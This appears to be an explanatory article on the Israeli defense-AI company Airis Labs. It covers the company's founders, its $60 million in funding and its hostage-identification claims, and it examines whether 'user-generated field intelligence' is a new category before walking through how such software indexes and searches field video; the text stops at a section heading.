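# Airis Labs: the Israeli defense AI company, its $60 million and its technology for reading field video

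## Airis Labs, its origins and its $60 million

Airis Labs is an Israeli-founded company that sells governments software for analyzing video and images. The software turns footage from phones, social media, security cameras, body cameras and drones into searchable records for analysts. The company presents the result as a new kind of product and calls it "user-generated field intelligence", a name it uses as a trademark. Noam Friedman, Amos Lahav and Rotem Abeles founded Airis in the spring of 2023, about six months before the Hamas-led October 7 attack on Israel, and said little about it in public for three years.

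Airis Labs announced itself and its $60 million in funding on May 27, 2026. Globes' *Israeli AI defense-tech co Airis Labs raises $60m* includes much of the announcement. The $60 million is the total that investors have put in since 2023, including a new $31 million round led by PSG Equity, an American investment firm. A little under half of the total therefore came from earlier funding, and the company had presumably already spent some of that.

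Much of the coverage rests on that one text. Friedman's remark that government teams have plenty of footage and too little "machine-readable understanding" also appears in Globes, in Ynet News' *Airis Labs exits stealth with $60M* and in SiliconANGLE's *AI video analysis startup Airis Labs raises $60M* (2026). Agreement among these outlets is good evidence of what Airis announced, but it doesn't independently confirm the facts. The fullest separate account is Sophie Shulman's *The secretive Israeli defense-tech startup that raised $60 million during wartime*, published in CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli business daily Calcalist. It draws on an interview with Friedman, and its source for the early history is still the company's chief executive.

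A startup in "stealth" hires, builds and sometimes sells without publicity, usually so that competitors learn of it late. A company that works for intelligence agencies has a further reason, since its customers want secrecy too. Airis kept its product, customers and finances quiet, but its name and its work in defense were public by the end of 2023. TLV Partners, the Tel Aviv venture capital firm that led its early funding, published *Patriotism as a Service*, a call for Israeli founders to start defense companies, in November 2023. It named Airis as the firm's only defense investment so far and promised more details soon. Yonatan Mandelbaum, a partner at the firm, mentioned Airis again a month later in an interview for CTech's *Israel perfectly positioned to spearhead a defense tech renaissance*.

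### The founders

Friedman is chief executive, and Abeles is chief product officer and responsible for development. Lahav runs the American side. Globes calls him general manager for the US, while The Next Web calls him chief business officer in *Airis Labs comes out of stealth with $60M and a video-intelligence pitch*.

All three are in their forties. According to CTech, they held senior positions in Israel's intelligence community and defense-technology business. It lists their employers as the Prime Minister's Office, Palantir Technologies and several cybersecurity companies. Israel's foreign and domestic intelligence services, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, both answer to the prime minister, so a career "in the Prime Minister's Office" could include work for either. Palantir is an American company that built its business on data-analysis software for intelligence agencies. It is well known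 for sending its engineers to work in customers' offices and adapt the software there. *Airis Labs*, an article by Chowdhry (2026) for the business site Pulse 2.0, lists such "forward deployments" among the founding team's experience.

The other descriptions partly overlap with these. TLV Partners' *The New Battlefield*, the post in which the firm finally explained its investment, says the founders came from "Israeli Special Operations and Palantir". Ynet News adds that they have experience selling to governments. The Next Web adds that much of the founding team has a background in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence corps, and that some of the wider staff previously worked at Meta. The only biography of an individual founder is a short one of Friedman in ICON's *Airis Labs*, a profile on the site of a Silicon Valley network for Israeli entrepreneurs. It says he has more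 than two decades of experience across government, cybersecurity companies and startups, but doesn't name any of them.

These accounts describe the three founders as a group, so it is unclear which of them worked at Palantir, for how long, or who served in which unit. That is normal for people who have worked in intelligence, and nothing in the record contradicts the general picture. But the descriptions come from the company and its investors, and the investors rely heavily on the founders' experience in their case for the company. Eyal Waldman, a board member, said in the announcement that the founders understand the mission "because they've lived it".

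### The rounds and the missing $18 million

Young technology companies usually raise money in rounds. In each round, investors buy newly issued shares, and the price they pay sets a value for the whole company. One investor normally leads the round, negotiating the terms and often investing the most. Some companies raise a small "pre-seed" sum before the seed round, often from angel investors, who are individuals investing their own money. The seed round pays for building a product. Series A and Series B are the first two large rounds after the seed, and their letters come from the classes of preferred shares that investors receive.

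Waldman was Airis's first investor, CTech reported. He founded Mellanox Technologies, an Israeli maker of networking equipment for data centers, which Nvidia bought for about $7 billion. TLV Partners invested next and led both the seed round and the Series A. The other backers are two investment firms, StepStone Group and Redseed Ventures, and three more angel investors, Jeff Horing, Yasmin Lukatz and David Chinn.

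Unlike these investors, PSG Equity practices growth equity, buying into companies that already have a product and customers and want to expand. The firm was founded in 2014 and has backed more than 130 software companies, according to The Next Web. Rotem Shacham, the PSG director who led the investment, also served in Unit 8200, and The Next Web found the fit between investor and company unsurprising. Such a shared background probably helps an investor judge a product whose users cannot talk about it, but it also means that the endorsement came from inside a fairly small professional circle.

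The arrival of PSG, a growth investor, suggests that Airis had some sales to show, though neither company has published a revenue figure. Globes describes the other participants in the round as previous investors, which makes PSG the only new one. It counts in Airis's favor that investors who already knew its finances put in more money, though they also had an existing stake to protect.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Basis |
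|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | April 2023 | Unknown | Eyal Waldman | Date and round from a startup database only; CTech confirms that Waldman invested first |
| Seed | Closed September 2023 | Unpublished; at most about $18 million | TLV Partners | Date and lead from CTech; ceiling by subtraction |
| Series A | June 2024, from a startup database only | $11 million | TLV Partners | Amount and lead from CTech |
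| Series B | Announced May 27, 2026 | $31 million | PSG Equity | Company announcement |
| Total | | $60 million | | Company announcement |

The newest round, of $31 million, was a Series B. The announcement uses that term, and CTech lists the earlier Series A separately, with its own amount. SiliconANGLE called the newest round a Series A, and Chowdhry wrote "Series A" in the headline and "Series B" in the text. Both were describing the same round, since SiliconANGLE says it made up "just over half" of the total, which matches the $31 million.

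The size of the seed round is less certain. Subtracting $31 million and $11 million from the $60 million total leaves $18 million. The only earlier financings on record are the seed and the possible pre-seed, so the seed is unlikely to have exceeded $18 million, allowing for rounding in the total.

Startup databases are a poor authority here, though they appear to offer an answer. Startupim's *Iris Labs*, which misspells the company's name, lists a seed round of $18 million in September 2023. A second Startupim entry describes the $11 million first as the seed round and later as a Series A from June 2024. It assigns the $18 million to an undisclosed, undated round and labels it "quoted-total", which suggests that its compiler did the same subtraction. It also ends the company's legal name with "Sdn. Bhd.", the suffix of a Malaysian private company. A third entry, Startupim's *Airis Labs*,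 lists three rounds and marks the total raised as undisclosed.

A different database has a better lead. Village's *TLV Partners*, a list of the firm's investments, shows an $18 million round on September 13, 2023 for an unnamed company, with TLV Partners as the only investor. The month and the amount both match, but the investment would have been unusually large by the firm's own account. Chowdhry (2023), in *TLV Partners*, reported that when the firm opened a $250 million fund in August 2023, it planned first investments of $4 million to $8 million and a limit of $20 million for any one company over its life. Investing $18 million alone would have more than doubled the top of that range and used nearly the whole limit on a company a few months old. Other investors may have shared the round, and databases often miss them. An $18 million seed would also have been larger than the Series A that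 followed it, which is unusual. The seed probably made up most or all of the $18 million, but that is a guess from matching numbers. Neither the May announcement nor the two TLV Partners posts give a figure.

These sums are small compared with the total raised by Israeli startups. Startups of all kinds in Israel raised a record $15.6 billion in 2025, up from $12 billion the year before, according to figures from the industry tracker Startup Nation Central cited in The Washington Post's *Israeli military tech start ups cash in on two years of war* (2026). The Airis Series B equals about one five-hundredth of the 2025 total.

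The second Startupim entry, which copies data from Israel's company registry, shows that Airis changed its articles of association on June 22, 2026 and added a director the next day. The entry does not identify the director, but lead investors commonly ask for a board seat, so the timing fits the closing of a funding round.

### October 7 and the hostage claim

Friedman told CTech that the founders built the first version of the Airis platform on lessons from the war in Ukraine. He did not tell CTech what those lessons were, but TLV Partners, an Airis investor, has written that drone footage of fighting at the front reaches the messaging service Telegram within minutes. Soldiers and civilians on both sides record the war, and an intelligence agency that wants to use this material has far more of it than its analysts can watch.

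On October 7, 2023, gunmen led by Hamas crossed from Gaza into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The attack left behind a great deal of video. TLV Partners recalled that some of the attackers broadcast their actions live on phones they had taken from their victims. Friedman said Airis immediately received requests to extract intelligence from drone, field camera and body camera footage, and from TikTok videos.

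Airis had seven employees at the time. They called in volunteers they knew from the intelligence units and organizations where they had served, and "within a few days we were already deploying the system", Friedman said. He added that feedback was instant, so the team could see what worked and what did not. He believes Airis differs from its competitors mainly because everything at the company "was built during a war and from a war zone".

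Evidence from before the 2026 publicity supports parts of this story. Registry data show that the company was incorporated on March 28, 2023. It very likely had money as well. Shahar Tzafrir, the managing partner of TLV Partners, told CTech in *There's a major tectonic shift happening in the defensetech industry* that the firm had made one of its first two defense investments before October 7 and the other after. Since TLV Partners could name only Airis in November 2023, Airis is almost certainly the earlier investment, which is consistent with a seed round in September.

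It is also plausible that security agencies would turn to a company of seven people. Hagai Balshai, who founded the Israeli robotics startup Robotican, told The Washington Post that the attack awakened the military, which quickly went to private technology companies for help. Balshai was speaking about the whole sector and has his own interest in that account, but he describes the same shift from another company's perspective.

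The evidence for the deployment comes from Friedman and his investors. Rona Segev, a co-founder of TLV Partners, praised the team's "unusual speed from founding to real-world deployment" in a statement that Chowdhry quoted. As a shareholder, her firm had inside knowledge of the company but also a financial interest in it. TLV Partners wrote about Airis in November 2023, weeks after the events, and called the company incredible but did not mention any wartime work. Secrecy could easily explain the omission, so it is weak evidence against the story. The detailed version dates from two and a half years later, when the company was introducing itself to the public.

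Friedman's summary also doesn't quite fit his own chronology. If the team could deploy a system within days of the October 7 attack, it must have built much of that system over the preceding six months, using the lessons from Ukraine. The war presumably reshaped the product and supplied it with real footage.

The volunteers make it hard to judge how much the software contributed to any result. Veterans of intelligence units are skilled at this kind of work, and they were working on the same footage as the seven employees and the unfinished program. Friedman's account gives no way of separating the software's contribution from the people's work. If a result depended mainly on the volunteers, a later customer could learn little from it about what the product can do without them.

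The Jerusalem Post reported that the system's processing of information "assisted security forces in identifying and locating hostages" after the massacre and helped map terrorist operatives and the areas where they were active. The newspaper called the resulting intelligence picture critical in the chaos of the war's first phase.

The Jerusalem Post states this as fact, without citing an agency, official or document or describing a case. The sentences before and after it include phrases such as "the company notes" and "according to the company", and the article quotes only Friedman and Waldman. The passage therefore appears to be the company's own account with the attribution left out. Globes and Ynet News also covered the funding but did not mention hostages.

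The wording could describe very different achievements, and The Jerusalem Post does not say which of them the system helped with. In the first days after the attack, Israeli authorities did not know who was dead, who was missing and who was in Gaza. Identifying a hostage could have meant finding a missing person's face in a clip that showed them alive in captivity, which would have mattered to the family and to the official count. Locating a hostage could have meant establishing where a camera last recorded them, or working out where in Gaza the captors were holding them, a much harder task for which video is seldom enough.

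There is better evidence that artificial intelligence in general played some part. The State Comptroller of Israel, the country's public auditor, wrote that AI "contributed to the identification and location of hostages and fatalities" during the war. An official auditor has no product to sell, so the statement is credible evidence that software of this general type was useful. The passage names no company, however, so it doesn't confirm that Airis supplied any of the systems involved.

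### Washington, Tel Aviv and the new money

Reports describe Airis's location differently, but their accounts are compatible. Ynet News and Chowdhry put its headquarters in the Washington, D.C., area, with operations in Tel Aviv. The Next Web calls it "Tel Aviv-founded", and CTech reported that most of the staff work in Tel Aviv and a smaller group around Washington. The registry data show an Israeli private company with a Tel Aviv address. The founders appear to have placed the formal headquarters near the American government while most of the staff stayed in Israel.

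Airis's expansion follows a route that TLV Partners described for Israeli defense startups in 2023. The firm argued that Israel has five to ten agencies that can serve as first customers, and that satisfying a few of them makes it easier to sell in the United States and Europe because foreign governments respect those agencies. Airis worked in Israel first and is now spending on expanding abroad. CTech reported that it already takes part in a US Army program for adopting new technology faster.

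CTech reports 50 employees and The Jerusalem Post about 50, while Ynet News and Chowdhry report 45. All four were writing at the time of the announcement, so the difference could come from rounding or from how they counted part-time staff. By either count, the company is small but has grown about sevenfold since October 2023.

Airis Labs will use the new funds to expand its US operations, hire staff, and speed up product development, according to the announcement in Globes. SiliconANGLE mentioned product development and "go-to-market initiatives", meaning sales and marketing. *A Visual Intelligence Startup Raised $60 Million*, in the Israeli homeland-security trade publication iHLS, described expansion in both the US and Israel. CTech emphasized the Israeli development center, where the company wants to do much of its hiring as it doubles its workforce. The Jerusalem Post reported that the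 doubling is planned for 2026 and that the company is recruiting in Israel for development, product, research, data and infrastructure.

These reports suggest that most of the engineers will work in Tel Aviv and that the American money will go largely to winning and serving government customers, although Airis has not published a split between the two. Doubling would bring the company to between 90 and 100 people by the end of 2026. The second Startupim entry still showed 45 employees in early September, but that figure may be left over from May.

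## What "user-generated field intelligence" means

Airis defines its category mainly by listing its sources. Besides phones, social media, security cameras, body cameras and drones, the announcement in Globes lists digital forensics, which here means recovering files from devices such as seized phones and hard drives. Chowdhry adds "customer repositories", presumably the archives of footage that agencies already hold. Airis says it turns all of this into machine-readable intelligence, meaning records of who and what the footage shows, where and when, structured so that software can search and combine them. It calls the category "distinct from traditional video analytics, open-source intelligence, or generic data fusion", but in the announcement it did not explain the differences.

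An undated description in Startupim's *Airis Labs Overview* is narrower. It presents Airis as "the only solution" that turns user-generated content into a weapon against terrorism, and it mentions neither street cameras nor drones. User-generated content ordinarily means video, images, sound or text made by ordinary people or combatants, as opposed to material from an agency's own sensors. The name therefore suits this version of the product better than the launch version, which includes cameras that governments install and run. The narrower description may be the older one, in which case Airis widened the category and kept the name.

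Startupim prints the name with a ™ symbol. In the United States, a company can use that symbol to claim a name without registering it, so the symbol doesn't show that anyone besides Airis accepts the category.

### The four neighboring activities

Video analytics is software that detects predefined objects or events in camera feeds, such as a person crossing a line. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a report about a police video project on CORDIS, the EU's research-results site, describes it as using computer vision to find and recognize objects, people and scenes. A typical commercial product is Irisity's IRIS+, which connects to networked cameras, produces detections, categories and alerts, and lets users search recordings. The customer usually owns the cameras, or has an arrangement with the owner, and knows where each one is and which way it points.

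American agencies define open-source intelligence by where the information comes from. The CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024) defines it as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific intelligence need. A public post, a newspaper article and a satellite image sold by a private company all qualify. A person, publisher or platform outside the agency controls the source and can usually delete it. Because of the word "exclusively", an assessment that also relies on a seized phone is no longer purely open-source.

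In intelligence work, media exploitation means extracting useful information from captured or collected media. The US government's full term is "document and media exploitation", or DOMEX. *Document and Media Exploitation* (2007), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, limits the term to documents and electronic media that the government physically controls and that are "not publicly available". The work consists of processing, translating and analyzing this material and passing on the results. The Department of Defense's *DoD Document and Media Exploitation (DOMEX)* (2011) applies nearly the same definition to the armed forces and lists passports, photos and videos among its examples of captured media.

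Data fusion combines records from several sources into one picture. If a coastal radar and a harbor camera record the same ship, fusion software merges their records into a single track. The sources can belong to anyone, and none of them has to be video.

| Activity | What it takes in | What it puts out | Who controls the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video analytics | Live feeds and recordings, usually from installed cameras | Detections, alerts and search results | Usually the customer or a partner |
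| Open-source intelligence | Public or commercially available information | Assessments that meet an intelligence need | People, publishers, platforms and data sellers |
| Media exploitation | Captured or collected documents and media that are not public | Translations, analysis and reports | The government, which physically holds the material |
| Data fusion | Records of any kind from several sources | One combined picture | Anyone |
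| User-generated field intelligence | Phone, social media, forensic, security-camera, body-camera and drone footage, and customers' archives | Searchable records of people, objects, places and events | Members of the public, platforms, the customer or other agencies, depending on the source |

The established terms overlap. Open-source intelligence and media exploitation describe how an agency obtained its material, while video analytics and data fusion describe what software does with it. An analyst who runs an object detector on a public TikTok clip is using video analytics to produce open-source intelligence. Airis's category overlaps with all four, so it can be "distinct" only in the sense that none of them covers all of it.

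### Testing the boundary

A public TikTok clip of an attack is user-generated, because a bystander or an attacker filmed it on a phone and posted it. It is also open-source material by the CIA's definition, so the supposed difference between Airis's category and open-source intelligence does not apply to it. American analysts have a standard for handling such clips, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which, according to Pangea Research, covers how to cite, describe and preserve public information, including social media posts.

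A video on a seized phone is usually user-generated too, since the owner or someone the owner knows probably recorded it. But it isn't public, and once the government holds the phone, the video falls under media exploitation. If the owner had also uploaded it to TikTok, an analyst who found it there would be doing open-source work. The official terms separate that analyst from the forensic examiner who copies the video from the phone, partly because different legal rules apply to them, even though both are looking at the same footage. Software that matched the two copies would help both of them.

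Airis's category includes both clips that people film themselves and footage from fixed street cameras. The latter is not user-generated in the ordinary sense, because a city, police force or business chose the camera's position to watch a place. *Aladdin Video*, from the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, describes a program from around 2010 and contrasts "planned surveillance" with "unconstrained" clips from anyone who owns a digital camera.

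A military drone feed is even further from the ordinary meaning of "user-generated". The armed forces own the aircraft, a trained crew points the camera, and the video normally arrives with data about time and position. Some drone footage is user-generated, such as a hobbyist's recording or a clip a fighter posts on Telegram. Airis lists "drones" without distinguishing the two, and The Next Web includes "drone feeds" among the platform's inputs, so the category appears to cover military feeds too.

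Oracle, the American software company whose cloud service can host the Airis platform, also draws this boundary inconsistently in a post promoting the product. The post first gives drone footage as an example of user-generated content, but later groups drones with security, body-worn and dash cameras as "other forms of video" that Airis can process. Body cameras are just as hard to classify, because police wear them as official equipment, but Hamas fighters also wore them on October 7 and recorded their own footage as combatants.

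Most of the material on Airis's list comes from people or devices at the scene of events, so "field" describes it well, but only some of it is "user-generated". The platform may also use material from outside the field, because Airis said in its announcement that the platform takes in "all visual sources".

### Is the category new?

Airis's announcement did not argue that its category is new, but the coverage suggests a case for it. Nobody plans field footage as a set. iHLS describes it as unsynchronized, in different formats and of varying quality, and CTech adds that it shows events from conflicting perspectives. Older tools each handle one source or one task, so an analyst may need separate programs to read text in an image, detect objects and work with maps. These tools cannot easily show how one clip relates to another. By this reasoning, governments need a different kind of system,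 built for mixed and messy footage.

The description of the footage is accurate, but researchers have worked with such material for years. *Creating HAVIC*, a 2012 paper about a collection of internet video for testing search systems, lists many of the same difficulties, including moving cameras, poor resolution, compression, background noise, distant speech and multiple languages. Researchers first used the collection in a test where systems had to find clips of a given event, such as someone making a cake. IARPA's Aladdin program had a similar goal. According to AFCEA, an American association for defense and intelligence professionals, a user would supply a written description of an event and some example videos, and the system would retrieve clips of that event from a massive collection.

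The description also doesn't fit the street cameras on Airis's list. They film from known positions, often around the clock, and usually record the time. Ordinary video analytics was made for such footage.

The claim that older tools were narrow has better support. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack*, a briefing by IARPA program manager Terry Adams, lists separate programs for separate problems: Finder for geolocation (working out where someone recorded an image), Aladdin for social media video, DIVA for events across several cameras and Janus for face recognition. Police forces had less to work with. In *VICTORIA*, its page about a European project, the French computer science laboratory IRIT describes investigators who still did most of their video work by hand after the attacks in Paris, Brussels, Nice and Barcelona. The only technology they had to speed up their analysis was the fast-forward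 button, according to CORDIS's *Video analytics for faster criminal investigation*.

Several research projects tried to overcome this narrowness before Airis existed. In the early 2010s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a program called Visual Media Reasoning for photos and videos from laptops, phones and memory cards that American forces had confiscated from adversaries. According to DARPA's *VMR*, an analyst would be able to ask what make a vehicle was, whether a person was on a watch list or where a building stood. ScienceBlog described the goal as extracting "the who, what, where and when" from unstructured footage, which is close to what Airis promises. The program also addressed the problem of single-task tools. In *The DARPA Visual Media Reasoning Program*, Geertsen (2013) asked whether a supervising system could greatly improve results by combining the output of many "fragile"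 vision algorithms.

The European project VICTORIA, which ended in 2020, came even closer to Airis's mix of sources. Its CORDIS description lists the devices that now record city life: surveillance cameras, smartphones, dash cams, drones and body-worn devices. According to CORDIS, the project planned an open video analysis platform and field trials with police. The University of Konstanz's *Video Analysis for Investigation of Criminal and Terrorist Activities* also describes a "4D" crime scene reconstruction that would let an investigator view many recordings of the same scene together. This is an attempt to solve the problem of unsynchronized clips. Another project, described in Vicomtech's *Petty cRiminality diminution through sEarch and Analysis*, planned an archive that would accept images and video from citizens' phones as well as surveillance systems.

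These precedents show that the idea is old, but not that agencies had a finished product. DARPA qualified its promises with "if successful". VICTORIA aimed for technology readiness level 6, the stage at which a prototype works in a realistic setting. Kitware (2014), an American software contractor, did call large-scale understanding of internet video "ready for transition to focused intelligence operations", but it was presenting its own work. Its slides show software linking videos by event type and visual features. AI models have improved greatly since then, and one general model can now do several jobs that once needed separate algorithms. Airis could therefore be early in selling a working system for the whole mix without having invented the category.

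Analysts and investigators were also combining this kind of material before Airis named it. The Department of Defense directive made the National Media Exploitation Center, which several American agencies share, the department's central clearinghouse for captured documents and media. It also required standard methods and rapid sharing. Outside government, investigators of the war in Sudan work with large amounts of phone video. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates conflict and illicit networks, stores partners' evidence on its platform, Horizons, and emphasizes keeping it admissible in court. C4ADS uses "user-generated" in the ordinary sense, for photos and videos of the conflict that people took with smartphones.

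The argument also doesn't fully support its conclusion. Messy footage and narrow tools are good reasons to build better software, but better software doesn't by itself create a new kind of intelligence. When the Pentagon revised its DOMEX directive in 2020, after a decade of rapid progress in computer vision, it updated an official's title and some references but didn't change its definition of DOMEX.

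### One index or a new name

The best argument for the label is that Airis offers one index across all the sources. As SiliconANGLE explains, an index is a collection of shortcuts for finding an item in a database without going through everything, and video often lacks one. An analyst might see a white pickup truck in a TikTok clip and want to know whether it also appears on street cameras or in videos from seized phones. A common index could let the analyst check with one search instead of running three in separate tools and comparing the results by eye.

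No established term covers all of that search. Open-source intelligence excludes the seized phones, media exploitation excludes the public clip, and video analytics usually covers only the cameras a customer can connect to. Data fusion works only after someone has turned the footage into records. An agency that wants to buy the whole capability could reasonably want a name for it.

However, every part of the combination already has a name, and so does combining intelligence sources. Agencies call that "all-source analysis", and the ODNI directive lists it among the activities that media exploitation supports. Oracle had good reason to promote its partner's term, yet it called the product "AI-enabled media exploitation" and did not use Airis's phrase. Ynet News and The Next Web both attributed the category to the company. The trademark also makes competitors unlikely to use the term for their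 own products, and an agency comparing several products would need a neutral term anyway.

A customer could test the technical differences by checking whether one search reaches every source, whether the software can handle dark or shaky footage, and whether it can match a vehicle across clips from different cameras. iHLS also reports that users can search with images as well as text. These are mostly improvements on earlier systems, but they could save analysts a great deal of work. Calling government cameras "user-generated" is marketing, and so is separating the category from open-source intelligence when public posts are one of its main sources. The common index, if it works, is a good reason to buy such a product, but it does little to show that this is a new branch of intelligence.

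### From counterterrorism to disaster response

The six uses for Airis listed in Oracle's post show how far the category now extends beyond stopping terrorist attacks. The right-hand column below gives the established activity that seems closest to each.

| Use in Oracle's list | Material | Closest established activity |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical intelligence and force protection | Frontline video, public posts and other media from the field | A mixture of all four |
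| Counterterrorism | Livestreams, propaganda videos, symbols, speech and online activity | Mostly open-source intelligence |
| Trafficking and border security | Public media, seized devices and field-collected content | Open-source intelligence and media exploitation |
| Digital forensics and law enforcement | Seized phones, hard drives, cameras and memory cards | Media exploitation |
| Local operations | Investigative leads and incident reports from several agencies | Data fusion |
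| Disaster response | Civilian video and public social media posts | Open-source intelligence |

Oracle says Airis "can support" these needs, and it has cloud services to sell to the same agencies, so the list describes a market rather than actual deployments. CTech does report that Airis works with law enforcement and customs agencies, which would fit the entries on policing and borders.

The entry for local operations fits the category least. Investigative leads and incident reports are often plain text, and linking them across police departments is ordinary data fusion that doesn't require video. Disaster response suits the name "user-generated field intelligence" better than most of the other uses because it draws on what civilians film and post during a flood or an earthquake. Rescuers could use this material to find damaged buildings, blocked roads and people who need help.

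## How footage becomes machine-readable intelligence

Software must convert very different recordings into records of the same form before it can put them in a common index. Airis has outlined its method but published few details. Most of the steps are standard practice, though, and recent research describes them closely enough to show what a system like this has to do.

### What Airis has published

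Oracle's post about Airis has the fullest public description of the software, including an architecture diagram. Oracle says the work is done by AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses the next step and calls other software to carry it out. It lists agents for planning, retrieval, entity resolution, inference and reporting. Judging by the names, planning agents break an analyst's request into tasks, retrieval agents look for relevant footage, and reporting agents write up the findings. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records refer to the same person, vehicle or place. Inference presumably means running AI models on the footage to identify what it shows.

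The diagram places an "Airis intelligence fabric" between the retrieval agents and the AI models. Oracle doesn't define the term. In software, a "data fabric" is a layer that lets users query several databases as if they were one, so the Airis fabric is probably the common index where the company stores and links its records.

Analysts appear to have two main tools. According to SiliconANGLE, a customer can set the platform to watch for dangers at a particular place, and a feed shows each event with a plain-language description, a location and a time. The second, an investigation tool, lets analysts retrieve clips by dragging and dropping. Oracle's example screen shows an AI-written summary of an image of an oil terminal with a tanker at the dock. From such a screen, analysts can check each inference and move to related footage and records. Oracle presents this human review as part of the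 design.

Airis Labs' job ads give some idea of its product's components. The 2025 ad *Applied Researcher* described the product as "combining several state of the art AI models" and asked for experience with language models, speech recognition or visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. An ad for a computer vision post listed face recognition, object recognition, detection and tracking. According to *Application Team Leader*, a small team called SPECTRA looks after the main web application. The ads are only indirect evidence of what the finished product does, because they describe the skills the company wanted.

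Airis has not published its models' names, training data or error rates. It probably measures errors, since its *Senior AI Product Manager* job listing includes defining metrics such as precision (the share of results that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant items that the system finds) among the duties. Web searches turn up no patent in the company's name, but Airis could have an application pending, since patent offices usually keep applications secret for the first 18 months.

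Friedman made one statement about training, telling CTech that the company's AI learns from "real-world operational data" and not from synthetic (artificially generated) data. He did not say whose footage this was. Oracle says sensitive data stays inside customers' own environments. If so, Airis could not simply take classified video back to Tel Aviv and train on it. It may have trained models inside a customer's environment, or used public clips and material that early customers agreed to share. Friedman also criticized competitors for relying on generic models. Since Airis says in its own ad that it combines existing kinds of model, its advantage, if it has one, probably lies in how it adapts and connects them.

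### One incident in four recordings

An invented incident makes the processing steps easier to follow. An explosion damages an electrical substation at the edge of a town, and investigators obtain four recordings:

- Phone A: a bystander's 40-second clip from Telegram, with no time or location data. The camera points away from the substation, so the clip contains the sound of the blast but not the flash.
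- Phone B: a two-minute original video on a phone that police seized that evening. The file includes a start time and GPS coordinates, and the flash is visible in the distance.
- Street camera: silent footage from a city camera that faces the substation's gate. The camera's clock is wrong.
- Drone: silent police footage from high above the town, with GPS time and position.

The investigators want to know which vehicles left the substation shortly before the blast and where they went.

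### Files, segments and detections

Processing starts with ingestion. The software copies each file, records its source and reads its metadata, the information about time, place and device that a camera stores with the picture. Forensic tools normally also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Phone B's metadata is useful, but Phone A's is missing because social media and messaging services usually remove it on upload. The Telegram post therefore shows only that the clip existed by 14:51.

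Good software also looks for copies at this stage. If 20 Telegram channels repost phone A's clip, there is still only one original recording, and a system that counted 20 would be far too confident. It is unknown whether Airis checks for copies. Oracle says Airis extracts audio, images, text, time sequences and metadata from video. Airis Labs' ad for a Senior Infrastructure Product Manager, online in April 2026, mentions connections to Amazon's S3 file storage and to Foundry, Palantir's data platform.

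The software then cuts each video into segments, because one description of an hour of footage would be too vague to search. *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* uses fixed eight-second clips in its 2026 system, which would divide phone A's recording into five clips. Fixed clips are simple, but a cut can fall in the middle of an event. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker from Twelve Labs, which makes AI models for video, said the company uses "semantic chunks" that follow meaningful stretches of time.

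Several models analyze the segments. An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognizes and attaches a label and a score between 0 and 1. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so a van crossing the street camera's view counts as one moving object instead of hundreds of separate vans. Text recognition reads signs and license plates, and speech recognition produces a timestamped transcript. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, writes a short description of the scene.

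In the street camera's footage, these models find a blue van with a roof rack and a dented rear door leaving the gate, but they can read only the last three characters of its plate. Both phones also show a blue van with a rack and a dent, and in phone A's clip someone off camera says the van came from the substation. The drone footage shows a blue vehicle from above. The system has four separate sightings and no basis yet for connecting them.

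All of these steps are common in the industry. In another promotional post, Oracle describes a competing product, Reka Vision, which also turns video into searchable descriptions and answers questions in ordinary language. Airis's job ads are consistent with the same tools.

### How a text query finds a clip

Labels help only if someone chose the right ones in advance. An analyst who searches for "van" will miss a clip that the software labeled "truck", and few systems have a label for "leaving in a hurry". Embeddings avoid this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a clip, an image or a sentence, and a good model gives similar lists to things with similar content.

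A model learns to do this from a large collection of captioned videos. Training moves the numbers for each video closer to those for its own caption and farther from those for other captions. Text and video end up in the same numerical space, so the software can compare a written query directly with unlabeled footage.

The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity. For a query *q* and a clip *v*, each a list of *n* numbers, the formula is:

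cos(*q*, *v*) = (*q*₁*v*₁ + *q*₂*v*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*v*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, where ‖*q*‖ is the square root of *q*₁² + *q*₂² + … + *q*ₙ². The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so they only need to compute the numerator.

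Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show how the search works. An analyst types "blue van leaving a gate", and the model turns the phrase into (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Clip | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van driving out of the gate | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
| Van parked at a market | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0 + 0 | 0.48 |
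| Empty street | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0 + 0.168 + 0 | 0.17 |

The software sorts the clips by score and shows the analyst the clip of the van at the gate first. It computed the clips' embeddings when the footage arrived, so at search time it only has to embed the query and compare it with them.

Embeddings take up little storage. At one embedding every two seconds, a thousand hours of video produces 1.8 million embeddings. If each consists of 768 four-byte numbers, the whole set takes up about 5.5 gigabytes, compared with about 2,250 gigabytes for the video itself at a typical 5 megabits per second. Comparing a query with every embedding requires about 1.4 billion multiplications, which a modern server can finish in a fraction of a second.

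Larger models tend to produce better embeddings but need more computing power. In *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for video embeddings, the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3-VL-Embedding averaged 75.8 out of 100 on finding videos from text, while the 2-billion-parameter version averaged 72.8. An agency with limited hardware might reasonably accept the lower score.

A high similarity score does not mean the clip shows the right action. *TraVEL* (Chen, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026) studied search in footage from cars. Before it was trained on the cars' actual paths, the model responded mostly to the scenery. It gave a similarity of 0.420 to two daytime clips of opposite maneuvers, one car speeding up into a left turn and the other slowing into a right turn, but only 0.123 to two clips of the same maneuver, one by day and one by night. After the training, the first pair scored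 0.094 and the second 0.462. In the substation case, a model without such training could easily rank a van entering the gate as high as a van leaving it. The scores are also not probabilities, since even the well-matched pair stayed below 0.5.

### Putting the clips on one clock

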